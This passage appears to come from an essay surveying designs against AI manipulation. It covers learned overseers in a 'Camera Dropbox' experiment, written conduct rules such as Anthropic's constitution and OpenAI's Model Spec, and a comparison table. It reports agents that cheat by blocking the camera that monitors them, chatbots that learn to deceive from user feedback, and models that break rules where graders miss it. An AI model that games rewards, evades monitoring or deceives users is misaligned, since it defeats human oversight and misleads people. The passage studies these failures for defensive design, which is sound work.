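Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested using a trained model as the overseer. On a small grid, an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by first blocking the camera monitoring it. The overseer estimated how likely each action was to be part of the intended behaviour and how likely it was to be part of cheating, and approved actions based on the difference.

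| Training | Cheated | Did the task as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| Approval from a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| Approval from the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The large loss in performance in the last row probably isn't a fair measure of the design. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most of the settings had only one run. Heath thinks the agent was probably undertrained, and notes that an agent that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. So the result doesn't show whether learned overseers are safe or useful.

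The experiments on assistants and tutors described earlier show more clearly how much benefit is lost. An assistant that learned from judges' ratings of single replies made most of the gain that looking ahead gave, but a tutor that learned only from judges lost around half of the benefit to the student. Those judges weren't forecasting the later effect of each step, so an overseer who did might preserve more of the benefit. Still, relying on approval seems to lose little where an outsider can recognise a good reply, and much more where the reply's value depends on how a particular student will respond.

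### Written rules of conduct

Some AI companies address manipulation by writing rules about which kinds of influence are acceptable and training their models to follow them. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, allows them to use evidence, sound arguments, and emotional appeals that are accurate and relevant, but forbids techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. If a model is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, the constitution treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong, which is close to Strudler's test.

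The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec forbid a model from steering users towards an agenda of its own, including by hiding relevant facts or emphasising them selectively. Unlike a simple ban on false statements, a rule like that covers the prosecutor who chose a slanted investigation.

These rules keep nearly all the good influence that a cut removes. Under them, a model can still warn, teach, ask questions and even try to change someone's mind. They also don't require anybody to draw a causal diagram or list a person's possible selves. But applying words such as "relevant" and "exploit" to each case takes a lot of judgement from the model or whoever grades its training.

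The rules don't remove the incentive to manipulate, either. If a company also rewards its model for users' reactions, the model can earn more reward by breaking the rules in ways the graders miss. Chatbots that had already been through safety training still learned to deceive when Williams and colleagues trained them on user feedback.

Enforcing a rule can also reduce an agent's good influence. In the tutoring experiment, strict judges nearly stopped the tutor from giving away answers, but students' success then rose much less. Much of the lost gain was not real learning, so students lost less learning than the drop suggests.

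### The designs side by side

Designers can combine these approaches. A news service could cut the path through political opinions, use a shield to check factual claims and have an overseer approve unusual requests. The cut would still prevent the agent from planning to improve anyone's politics, but the agent could warn readers about a flood.

| Design | Good influence it keeps | Bad influence it lets through | What designers need |
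|---|---|---|---|
| Cut preferences, leave beliefs open | Warnings and factual teaching | Useful lies, and the changes in taste they cause | A way to separate beliefs from preferences |
| Score by initial preferences | Help the original self wants | Lock-in, and Derek's misery | The person's preferences at the start |
| Score by preferences without the AI | Help that suits how the person would have developed | Derek's misery, and lock-in if the agent replans | A forecast of the person without the AI |
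| Allow only changes that would have happened anyway | Almost none that changes how people judge things | Little, if the forecast is right | The same forecast, and the effects of every policy |
| ParetoUD | Changes that every possible self prefers | Unpleasant methods with agreed results, such as Charlie's scare | Every reachable self and its ratings |
| Ask people how they want to change | Coaching and help with habits | Changes people endorse by mistake | Honest answers from before the agent's influence |
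| Shielding | Honest information and persuasion | Pressure, flattery and untested lies | A safe policy, a model of beliefs and the right claims to test |
| Approval in advance | Whatever an overseer can see is useful | Tricks within one step that fool the overseer | A competent overseer who doesn't rely on outcomes |
| Rules of conduct | Nearly all of it | Violations that graders miss | Good judgement about each case |
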